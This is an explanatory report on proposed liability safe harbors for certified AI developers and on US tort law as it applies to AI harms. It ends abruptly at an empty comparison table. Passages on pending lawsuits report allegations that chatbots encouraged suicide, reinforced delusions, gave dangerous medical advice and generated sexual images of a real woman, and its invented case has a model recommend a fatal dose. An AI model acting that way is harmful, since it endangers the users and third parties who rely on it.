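# Liability safe harbors for certified AI developers and what they cost injured plaintiffs

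## How injury lawsuits work and what a safe harbor changes

A liability safe harbor is a rule that reduces a defendant's legal liability if the defendant met a condition set in advance. American copyright and securities law have contained such rules for decades. Since 2025, legislators in California and Ohio have proposed one for artificial intelligence. Their bills would reduce a company's liability in injury lawsuits if a private body audits its AI model and certifies that the model meets safety standards.

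In a basic safe harbor, a state licenses private certifiers to write safety standards for AI models and audit models against those standards. Developers, the companies that build the models, choose whether to be audited. A developer that passes is protected from some or all of the lawsuits that injured people could otherwise bring.

Dean Ball worked out the idea in detail in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* would put it into law. Ohio's attorney general would license the certifiers, which the bill calls independent verification organizations (IVOs), and using one would be voluntary. In an injury suit over a verified model, the court would presume there was no liability. The plaintiff could overcome that presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of certain kinds of misconduct, a heavier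 burden than injury plaintiffs usually bear.

In California, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 began in 2025 with a full defense for certified models, but the version Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026 keeps the certifiers and drops that defense. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. The scheme is voluntary and takes effect on January 1, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from McNerney's office, though the state agency in charge has until the start of 2028 to decide how certifiers apply. Elsewhere the idea is at an earlier stage. A Virginia law of April 2026 directs a legislative commission to study it, as Fathom (2026) announced, and Connecticut's Senate Bill 5 provides for a pilot with up to five certifiers, according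 to the Connecticut General Assembly's summary (2026).

### What an injured person has to prove

A certificate's value to a developer depends on the law it displaces, which is mostly tort law. A tort is a wrongful act that injures someone or damages their property. The injured person (the plaintiff), rather than a prosecutor, brings a civil lawsuit for money against the person or company responsible (the defendant). Tort law is largely state law, which judges develop case by case and legislatures amend, so the details of the rules below vary from state to state. University of Iowa Pressbooks' *Introduction to Tort Law*, a textbook chapter, divides torts into intentional, negligent and strict liability torts. Few people expect an AI developer to injure a customer on purpose, so nearly all the relevant claims involve negligence or strict liability.

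Negligence is carelessness that causes harm. California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries that come from their "want of ordinary care or skill". *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill for legislators, starts from this rule. A plaintiff suing for negligence has to establish four things.

- **Duty.** The defendant owed the plaintiff some degree of care.
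- **Breach.** The defendant fell below the standard of care, the level of caution the law expects in the circumstances. For most people that is what a reasonable person would have done. For a doctor it is stricter: the prudence that prevails in the medical community, in the example that the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* gives.
- **Causation.** The harm would not have happened without the breach, and the connection between them is close enough that holding the defendant responsible is fair. Lawyers call the closeness requirement proximate cause. A careless defendant can still win on it, for instance if some unforeseeable act by a third person came in between.
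- **Damage.** The plaintiff suffered a real loss. A near miss supports no negligence claim, however reckless the conduct.

Certification matters most to the question of breach. A jury can judge a doctor against the customs of the medical profession, but frontier AI development has very little established custom. Much of the dispute over safe harbors is about whether juries or certifiers should decide what counts as reasonable care in training and testing a model.

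Under strict liability, the defendant pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. The rule applies mainly in product liability, the law of injuries from defective goods. According to the same *Introduction to Tort Law*, the plaintiff generally needs to show that the defendant was a commercial seller of such products and sold this one, that the product was defective at the time of sale, and that the defect caused an injury. Courts have justified the rule partly on the ground that a business can usually bear or insure against the loss more easily than the injured person can. The spread of strict liability from the 1960s on made it much easier for injured people to recover damages, as the Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014) recounts. From the 1980s, many states passed laws that made it harder again.

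The product liability claims that fit AI are defective design and failure to warn. A manufacturing defect, where something went wrong in the factory, has no obvious counterpart in software that every customer receives in the same form. In many states, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk at acceptable cost. Other states, at least for some products, test whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. A failure-to-warn claim applies when the seller should have warned people about a foreseeable danger and did not. Although this liability is called strict, both claims depend a good deal on what was reasonable, and the evidence is often much like the evidence in a negligence case.

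Product liability still differs from negligence in that it examines the product rather than the developer's conduct. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) favors it for AI because outsiders can rarely see a developer's practices. An auditor's finding that a developer took proper care bears directly on a negligence claim, but it doesn't settle a product liability claim, because a careful developer can still release a defective product.

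A plaintiff who wins receives compensatory damages for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost earnings, and for non-economic losses, such as pain or, after a death, the family's loss of companionship. Courts can also award punitive damages to punish conduct much worse than ordinary carelessness, but these awards are uncommon. The Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages must be "both reasonable and proportionate to the amount of harm" (Justia). Tort law is meant to deter harm as well as compensate for it, since the liability a company expects affects how much it spends on prevention. The California Senate Judiciary Committee treated compensation and deterrence as inseparable when it objected to SB 813's original liability shield.

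### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models) holds a certificate for its model. A small company offers the model to the public through a health app, which makes it a deployer, a business that uses a developer's model in its own product or service. A user asks the app how much of a medicine to take. The model recommends a fatal dose, and the user takes it and dies. The family can prove $6 million in losses, and the deployer has $1 million of insurance.

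Even if the family won its full claim against the app company, it would still be $5 million short unless the company had substantial assets of its own. The developer can pay, and it is the only other apparent defendant.

The family's claims would be ordinary. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* reports that people who have sued over consumer health apps have relied on state consumer protection, privacy and product liability law. The family might allege that the developer tested the model carelessly on medical questions, that a safer design would have caught dangerous doses before they reached the user, and that the developer failed to warn app builders about dosing errors it knew of.

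### The lawsuit from complaint to trial

The family begins by filing a **complaint**, which names the defendants, describes what happened and lists the legal claims. The family must allege facts that would amount to a claim if they were true, but it doesn't have to prove them yet. It has to make these allegations without having seen either company's internal information.

The developer will probably respond first with a **motion to dismiss**, which argues that the family should lose even if every fact in the complaint is true, because the law provides no remedy for those facts. The judge rules only on the law, and neither side offers evidence of what happened. In federal court, the family's case survives if its story is plausible; some state courts ask for less. In May 2025, for example, a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies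 proceed past this stage by treating its language model as a product. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* describes the ruling as a major expansion of tort law. The court did not decide whether the chatbot was defective.

If the case survives, **discovery** follows. Each side can demand relevant documents from the other, ask written questions, and examine witnesses under oath. A party that wants to withhold something has to justify it, for example by showing that it is a confidential exchange with a lawyer. Trade secrets usually have to be disclosed too, under an order that limits who may read them. This stage is probably decisive for the family, which starts with only the answer on the phone. The developer's files hold the test results on medical questions, the engineers' messages about dosing errors, the complaints from other app builders,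 and whatever the developer told its certifier.

After discovery, either side may ask for **summary judgment**, a ruling without a trial on the ground that the evidence leaves no real dispute about any fact that matters. The family now needs enough admissible evidence on each element of its claim for a reasonable jury to find in its favor. In a technical case that almost always means expert witnesses, and the family may lose at this stage if its expert cannot explain how a safer design would have worked. If the developer relies on an affirmative defense, which defeats the claim even if everything the family alleges is true, the developer bears the burden of proving the facts behind it. A single document may be enough if the defense is simply that the model held a valid certificate on the day of the death.

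The remaining claims go to **trial**. The family has to prove each element by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning it is more likely than not true. Punitive damages require clear and convincing evidence in many states. A jury usually decides whether the developer fell below the standard of care and what the loss was worth.

The great majority of cases end in dismissal or settlement, as Ball points out, and very few reach trial. The later stages still matter because they affect the amount of a **settlement**, an agreement to drop the case in return for payment, which the parties can reach at any time. A family with an even chance of winning $6 million would compare an offer with roughly $3 million, less the cost of reaching a verdict. A rule that halves the family's chances at trial will roughly halve the offer too, even if no judge ever applies the rule.

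A safe harbor changes who has to prove what at one or more of these stages. How much it changes depends on its legal form, which can range from an immunity that bars the claim to evidence that the jury may weigh. In the invented case, SB 813 as first drafted would have let both the developer and the app company defeat the family's claims by producing the certificate, unless there was proof that they had acted intentionally. Under the California law as signed, the case would go on and the jury could hear about the audit. Timing also matters, because if the developer can end the case before discovery, the family never learns whether the engineers knew about the dosing errors.

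### Supporters and opponents

The bargain's main backer is Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit that sponsored SB 813 and has promoted similar bills in other states. Its co-founder Andrew Freedman told Axios' *Bill spotlight* that certification would not remove all risk but would create "a system of less risk than the industry standard". Fathom also has a stake in the outcome. It estimated in 2025 that only a handful of organizations, including itself, had the expertise to become certifiers, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Ball, formerly an AI adviser at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, is a policy fellow at Fathom.

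Ball worries that if nothing changes, the first real safety standards for frontier models will come from judges and juries with no particular expertise, on whatever subjects the first accidents happen to raise. Ball thinks one bad ruling could set the American industry back by months. Ball also compares developers to phone companies, which people cannot sue when a swindler cheats them by telephone. Ball considers tort law reasonably well suited to the harms that people and businesses cause when they use AI, and would shield developers only where someone else misuses the model. The user of the health app did not misuse it, so Ball's version of the safe harbor might well leave the family's claim against the developer intact.

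Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, opposed the original SB 813, arguing that courts can already give weight to a good certificate. A company that met a meaningful standard can argue that it met its duty of care. On this view, the shield would matter when the certifier had set the standard too low, which is when injured people most need to be able to sue. That is a strong point, but a shield also spares a careful developer the expense and uncertainty of proving its care to a jury, which is a large part of what certification offers.

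Three consumer and public-interest groups, the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, the Children's Advocacy Institute and Tech Equity, jointly objected that the draft made an exception only for intentional misconduct, so a developer under competitive pressure could "recklessly cut corners" and keep its protection. They wanted the legislature to regulate AI developers directly. Industry groups also opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce complained about undefined terms such as "heightened care", and the trade association TechNet preferred existing standards bodies.

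By July 2026 the bill no longer offered developers a liability shield. Fathom still sponsored it, and TechNet and the Chamber still opposed it, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) no longer listed Consumer Attorneys or the three consumer groups as opponents. Their absence from the list is weak evidence of their reasons, but it is consistent with their written request the year before that the bill's author remove the shield.

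## Establishing what liability AI developers face now

A safe harbor is worth at most the liability it removes for a developer. In the hypothetical case, the family's claim was worth about $3 million before costs. If there is also a one-in-three chance that a judge will dismiss the case before anyone sees the developer's files, the claim is worth about $2 million. Complete immunity would save the developer that $2 million plus its legal bills.

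Nobody can yet estimate with much confidence how likely an injured plaintiff is to recover damages from an AI developer, because courts have decided few of the relevant legal questions. The odds also depend on who was hurt and how many people were. A person who used the model usually has an easier case than a stranger whom a user attacked, and a disaster that kills thousands raises problems of paying damages that a single death does not.

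### Whether a chatbot is a product

Product liability law covers only products, and courts have typically treated software as a service. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), from a University of Minnesota law journal, calls it unclear whether courts will treat language models differently.

The main ruling so far came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the Florida case. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that he had become addicted to a chatbot playing a *Game of Thrones* character and that its replies had encouraged him to kill himself. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead.

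Judge Conway accepted that courts generally do not treat words and ideas as products, but held that the Character AI app was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She counted the lack of age checks and reporting tools as defects. The law professor Eric Goldman analyzes the opinion in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. He thinks the distinction is illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does.

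The distinction would matter to the family in the invented case because a chatbot's written answer caused the death. They would have a better chance arguing that the defect was a missing check on dosing answers than that it was the answer itself. *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) shows the risk of challenging the answer. Two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and a federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. But the court accepted that aeronautical charts are products, because pilots use them as tools, and suggested that software might be too. A chatbot that recommends a dose has something in common with both the encyclopedia and the chart.

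Garcia also sued Google, where engineers had first built the underlying model. Conway allowed the claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component part. Goldman worries that under this reasoning, any company that supplies a model for someone else's app could be strictly liable for the app's harms. That would include the developer in the invented case. But Garcia alleged much more than supply, including that Google "substantially participated" in integrating its models into the app. A developer that sells the same access to every customer could try to distinguish itself on that ground.

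Conway ruled on a motion to dismiss, and one trial judge's decision does not bind other courts. FIRE, a free-speech group, explains in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal at once when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. The parties settled before an appeals court could review the ruling.

### What a developer owes to strangers

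People injured by a product can sue even if they did not buy or use it. California has let bystanders bring strict liability claims since *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), in which a defective car crossed the road and hit another vehicle. AI cases are harder when a user set out to hurt someone. American law generally does not require anyone to protect a stranger from another person's crime, unless they have a special relationship with the criminal or the victim. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which the California Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person.

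OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is now disputing the scope of that exception. On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, an 18-year-old ChatGPT user, killed two relatives at home and six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had earlier banned her account because of what she wrote, but she opened a second one (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Survivors and families sued in California, saying the company should have told the police. The province has also sued, alleging that OpenAI's leadership rejected an internal recommendation to notify law enforcement (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*).

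In September OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge suits, arguing that they belonged in British Columbia. On December 7 it challenged the claims themselves. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), a blog post relaying TechCrunch's report, quotes the company denying that it has a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn." OpenAI makes a similar argument about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman, and the company answers that it could not have known the plan and had no duty to warn.

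These suits combine two theories that a court may well separate. The first is that OpenAI's staff knew of a danger and kept quiet. That is a failure to rescue, and the law generally imposes no duty to rescue. The second is that the chatbot itself made the violence more likely. That is a claim of careless conduct by the company, and companies ordinarily owe strangers reasonable care in what they make and release. In *Garcia*, Conway found a duty on a version of this second theory because releasing the app had created "a foreseeable risk of harm", though the person harmed there was a user.

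The second theory is easier to argue when the model itself produces the harmful content. In *St. Clair v. X.AI*, a woman alleges that a chatbot turned photographs of her into sexually explicit images at other people's request. She sued the chatbot's maker but not the people who typed the prompts (National Law Review, *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?*, 2026). Her claims include defective design, failure to warn, negligence and public nuisance, and they don't require her to argue that anyone should have called the police.

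A victim's own warning may also change what the company has to do. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI over an ex-boyfriend who, she said, would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had already suspended his account when it learned of the situation. A San Francisco judge ordered the company to keep the account locked for several weeks and to give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The emergency order does not settle any question of damages, but it suggests that a third party who can identify herself and the threat is in a better position than the victims of a shooting that nobody had predicted.

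### Foreseeability, causation and the autonomy defense

A plaintiff who establishes a duty must still prove that the breach caused the injury. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold anyone else liable for a suicide or a deliberate killing, which they often treat as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation. They make exceptions where that act was the foreseeable danger.

Chat logs give both sides unusually concrete evidence. The ban on Van Rootselaar's first account helps the plaintiffs show that violence was foreseeable. They must also show that a call to the police would have prevented the attack, which depends on what officers would have done with the information. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Those figures are evidence of care, but they also suggest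 that the company's systems had detected something wrong many times.

When the harm comes from information a model provided, the developer can argue that the user would have found it elsewhere. That defense is strong if the information is in any library book, but much weaker if the model corrected an attacker's mistakes over weeks. For catastrophic misuse, foreseeability may be easier for plaintiffs to prove than causation. Frontier developers publish safety frameworks that name biological weapons and cyberattacks as risks of their models, so it would be hard for them to argue afterward that such an attack was unforeseeable.

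AB 316, a 2025 California statute in force since January 1, 2026, applies to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. They may not defend themselves by saying that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". In the invented case, neither company could avoid liability by arguing that the model set the fatal dose without human instruction.

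AB 316 creates no new claim and does not change the plaintiff's burden of proof. Defendants can still contest causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else was at fault. If a developer's agent broke into a hospital's computers, the developer could not defend itself by arguing that the agent acted autonomously, but it could argue that reasonable engineers would not have predicted the break-in. Developers may therefore be able to use some of the facts behind the barred defense as evidence on causation and foreseeability.

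### Money lost without an injury

Under the economic loss rule, a plaintiff generally cannot recover in negligence for lost money alone, without personal injury or property damage. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court applied the rule and refused to let local businesses sue for the customers they lost when a months-long gas leak drove residents out of a Los Angeles neighborhood.

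AI could cause purely economic losses on a large scale. If an agent disabled a payment network for a day, thousands of shops would lose sales, and hardly any would have a negligence claim. The network's owner might have a stronger claim, especially if it had a contract, though courts disagree about when lost or corrupted data counts as damaged property. Courts keep the rule limiting negligence claims for purely economic losses because one careless act can cost an unlimited number of people money. A safe harbor covering these losses would therefore change little for most victims, who can rarely recover them now.

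### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, so a social network is usually not liable for a user's libelous post. The statute does not protect a company for content it helped create, even in part, and a chatbot composes its replies. A developer can argue that a reply only reworks the user's prompt and other people's writing, but that is difficult to argue about advice that appears nowhere else.

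*The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts have rejected Section 230 defenses for chatbots. *Garcia* is not authority for that claim, because Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Conway to dismiss the case. It relied on the First Amendment, particularly users' right to receive speech.

Conway let the company assert its users' rights but was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech at that stage. *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* (Payne, 2025), an Associated Press report, describes her as rejecting the defense "at least for now". This is probably the least secure part of the ruling. Goldman thinks strings of words are plainly speech, and a commentary from the think tank AEI also argues that chatbot output is protected. If an appeals court agreed, plaintiffs could still win, since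 some speech, such as fraud and threats, can still create liability. But they would face the line of cases in which publishers and filmmakers have mostly defeated claims that their work inspired a death. Missing age checks might then be a safer basis for a lawsuit than anything the chatbot wrote, though Goldman doubts even this, arguing that the government cannot require websites to check ages.

### Arbitration clauses

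Terms of service often require users to settle disputes in arbitration, a private hearing without a jury, and bar them from joining class actions. Federal law requires courts to enforce most such agreements. An adult whose finances or health are harmed by relying on a chatbot may therefore never get a court hearing. Because arbitration is usually confidential, the result will not help the next plaintiff.

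The clauses are less useful in the cases developers have most reason to fear. Minors can generally cancel their contracts, and injured third parties never agreed to the clauses. States differ on whether a clause binds relatives who sue over a death. In the hypothetical case, the user accepted the app company's terms, so the developer would also have to show it can enforce an agreement it did not sign.

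Developers also use contracts to shift responsibility onto smaller companies that can do little to test or fix the model, according to *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of model legislation from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The family could still sue the developer despite such a clause, but the developer could then seek reimbursement from an app company with $1 million of insurance.

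### Harms larger than the company

Plaintiffs can't collect more than the defendant has. At $6 million per death, an accident that killed 100 people would cost $600 million, which a leading developer could probably pay. At the same rate, 100,000 deaths would cost $600 billion. A developer worth $50 billion could pay a twelfth of that, about $500,000 per death before legal fees, and would be judgment-proof for the rest. It may not be able to pay even that much, because much of an AI company's value lies in expected future business, which it might lose after the disaster.

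In practice, a developer's liability is capped at what the company is worth. Plaintiffs could never have collected most of the damages from the largest catastrophes, so a legal shield against that liability would cost them less than it appears to, though they would still lose the part the company could have paid.

### The record to December 2026

Character Technologies, its two founders and Google agreed to settle with Garcia in January 2026. They also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas, and the terms were not immediately available, Clare Duffy of CNN reported. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finish the agreement or ask to reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The settlements show that the defendants preferred paying something to continuing with discovery and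 trial, but without an amount, we can't tell from them what such a claim is worth.

Most of the pending cases involve OpenAI. On February 3, 2026, a California judge agreed to coordinate twelve of them in San Francisco (Superior Court, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). Of the eight suits described in the motion for coordination, five were over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, including two minors (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). In one of these five, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect.

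Newer suits look more like the invented case. In July a Florida pastor alleged that ChatGPT's medical advice had led him to put off treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. In the fall, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued, alleging that she died after ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off her anti-seizure medicine, as Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports. Causation should be simpler to prove in these cases than in the suicides, because the user did what the model recommended and the harm was physical. It also helps the plaintiffs that, unlike in the invented case, OpenAI supplied the product itself, so there is no app company to blame.

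The number of suits on behalf of third parties has grown quickly. Thirty more plaintiffs brought the Tumbler Ridge total to 37 claims in September, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that British Columbia's premier blamed the new suits on OpenAI's decision to walk away from mediation. In April, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself. The judge's only reason was that related state proceedings would not resolve all of the claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), so the ruling does not indicate whether OpenAI owed the mother any duty.

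On June 1, Florida became the first American state to sue OpenAI, and the state's attorney general wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Stan counted more than 20 suits against the company at about that time.

Reporting on these cases through early December includes no jury verdict against the developer of a general-purpose model, and no settlement with a published amount. If 20 suits and the 37 Tumbler Ridge claims were each worth the invented family's $6 million, and every plaintiff won in full, the total would be $342 million. Punitive damages could multiply that and more suits will come, but OpenAI has raised tens of billions of dollars. The liability visible today is a serious expense for developers but some way short of threatening their survival. They have more to fear from the first verdict, which would set a price for the other claims, and from a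 catastrophe, for which there is no record.

### Whether tort law suits frontier AI

Ball accepts that tort law is the default regime but argues that it is unpredictable and fits misuse of a general-purpose technology especially badly. A brake manufacturer can list the ways its brakes might fail, but an AI developer cannot list everything that hundreds of millions of customers might try to do with a model. Its liability for misuse would therefore depend on what a jury decides, after the event, that it should have blocked. A developer that responded by blocking more would also refuse honest users, such as nurses who ask about overdoses.

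The record supports Ball's claim that liability is unpredictable. Two years after Garcia sued, the case has ended without an appeals court ruling on any of the points that Conway decided. Ball's prediction that early accidents would determine which issues reached the courts has also held up, since the courts have heard a great deal about suicidal teenagers and almost nothing about biological weapons. But uncertainty hurts injured people as well as developers. A legislature could reduce it by writing down what developers owe, so uncertainty alone does not justify making them owe less.

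Ball's comparison with the telephone company is less convincing. A phone company does not write the swindler's lies and normally does not know about them. In *St. Clair* the model allegedly made the images, and before Tumbler Ridge OpenAI had reviewed the user's conversations closely enough to ban her. The comparison works best for a model that gave ordinary help to someone with a hidden purpose, such as translating a letter that turned out to be part of a fraud.

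In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil raises the opposite concern, that current law requires too little of developers. Negligence cases usually turn on whether the defendant should have taken a particular precaution. If a model causes harm that no known technique would have prevented, the plaintiff cannot identify a precaution the developer failed to take, and a jury is unlikely to consider whether the company should have built the model at all. Weil proposes that courts treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity subject to strict liability, as blasting already is.

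That would still not address disasters too large for anyone to pay for. Weil proposes charging developers for that risk in advance, while they can still pay, through punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal the same danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a model carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disaster costing $100 trillion. The expected cost is $1 billion. If the same weakness in the model is also likely to cause ten smaller accidents that the developer can pay for, the plaintiff in each would receive $100 million on top of compensation.

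The arithmetic behind Weil's scheme is sound, but the inputs are guesses, and a jury would have to choose between experts whose estimates might differ a thousandfold. Under current law, punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and $100 million for a minor accident would be hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's requirement in *State Farm v. Campbell* that they be proportionate to the harm. The scheme would probably need a statute, which might not survive a constitutional challenge.

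*U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), a primer by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey for the research organization RAND, concludes that tort law already poses a significant legal risk to developers that take inadequate precautions. This risk can extend to harm done by third parties who misuse or steal a model. The primer also stresses that courts' treatment of AI is uncertain and may vary considerably between states. Developers that fall behind the industry's leading safety practices increase their exposure, because juries can compare them with competitors. Better published standards therefore make negligence law work better even without a safe harbor, because juries can use them to judge what a careful developer does.

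Ball and Weil mainly disagree about whether developers can prevent misuse at a reasonable cost. Liability gives a developer a reason to stop attackers if it can do so cheaply, but otherwise works more like a tax on releasing capable models. Weil would accept the tax because someone has to bear the cost of the harm, while Ball thinks it would fall on a lot of useful activity. The answer probably depends on the type of misuse, since screening requests about dangerous viruses should be much easier than detecting a fraud that looks like normal business mail.

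The argument has become more important because the Trump administration favors liability over new rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks say existing liability law would work better than regulation. Legal experts told Eastland there were few precedents on who pays when an AI agent causes damage, or on how careful its developer has to be. Shielding developers from lawsuits would do more harm if the government relies on those lawsuits instead of regulation.

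### Bills that would enlarge liability

Several proposals would resolve the open questions in favor of plaintiffs. None is law, but a developer deciding what a certificate is worth has to consider that one might pass.

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would settle nationwide whether product liability applies to AI by making developers liable for defective design, failure to warn, breach of express warranty and unreasonably dangerous products. People could sue in federal court, alone or as a class, within four years of discovering the harm and its cause. The bill would also make contract terms unenforceable if they waived rights, dictated where or how a claim could be heard, or unreasonably limited liability, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's section-by-section summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership,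 Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. That would remove most of the protection developers get from arbitration clauses.

Under the bill, the app company in the hypothetical case would be dismissed from the suit if the developer were solvent and before the court, unless the app company had substantially modified the model or intentionally misused it. If the developer could not be made to pay, the app company would be liable in its place. The bill would apply to any suit filed after it passed, even if the injury happened earlier.

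For anyone drafting a state safe harbor, the bill's most important provision is the one that would override conflicting state laws while allowing stronger protections. A state rule that shielded certified developers from liability would likely conflict with the bill, and even if it didn't, it could not easily block a federal claim. Developers might then have paid for audits to qualify for a safe harbor that no longer worked.

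Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts released a draft of the CLAIM Act on October 7, 2026. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers and would clarify liability when developers' agents cause harm. Third parties currently have the weakest claims of any plaintiffs. Because Ball's shield covers misuse by third parties, a law like this would make the shield more valuable to developers and increase what injured people lose because of it.

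A narrower bill from Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). A safe harbor against injury suits would not ordinarily protect anyone from prosecution. Florida's attorney general wants fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring for companies whose chatbots take part in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*.

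The effect of the Senate's duty-of-care draft on developers' liability is harder to predict. John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are negotiating a bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, subject to a challenge in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), relaying a Reuters report, said in September that no text had been published and that the draft would override state AI laws. A federal duty helps an injured person only if the statute lets that person sue or lets a state court use the duty as its standard. If the final bill let only the government enforce the duty and also displaced state injury law, it would reduce developers' liability despite imposing a duty of care.

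The most far-reaching proposal is the Future of Life Institute's model bill of July 2026, which a legislator would have to take up before it could become law. It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which it defines as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The thresholds apply to a single event or to any 12-month period. The bill covers general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train and are powerful enough to cause such harm. Deployers, universities and users would be exempt.

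Several of its clauses address obstacles that plaintiffs now face. The developer could not argue that the model acted on its own, a defense AB 316 also bars. Nor could it enforce an arbitration clause or make its customers cover its losses. A developer that released a model's weights, the files that let anyone run it, would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes caused by any version of it. Victims would not have to prove a defect or carelessness, so a certificate of good practice would not protect the developer from liability unless the legislature added an exception.

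Strict liability doesn't help plaintiffs collect from a company that has run out of money. The Future of Life Institute's summary lists no requirement to carry insurance or set funds aside. The bill could make the difference between full compensation and none after an accident that killed a few hundred people, but if 100,000 died, their families would win more easily and still have to divide whatever money the developer had left.

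## Choosing the legal form of the protection

Depending on the legal form legislators choose, a certificate can be just one more piece of evidence for the jury, or it can end the lawsuit before the injured person sees any of the developer's files. The name of the form doesn't reliably show how strong the protection is. California's first draft offered a "defense" and Ohio's bill offers a "presumption", but either would block nearly every suit over ordinary carelessness.

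Most of the differences between the legal forms concern which party carries each of two burdens. A party with the burden of production must put forward enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find a fact. A party with the burden of persuasion, often called the burden of proof, must convince the jury, and loses if the jury can't decide. In an ordinary negligence suit the plaintiff already carries both burdens on the question of carelessness, so a rule that assigns her either one will change very little.

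To compare the forms, suppose that in the health-app case, the certified developer's engineers saw the model recommend dangerous doses during testing, and the company released it anyway without telling the certifier. The family does not know this when it sues.

| Form, from weakest to strongest | What the family must prove | Discovery of the developer's files | Earliest point at which the certificate can end the case |
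|---|---|---|---|
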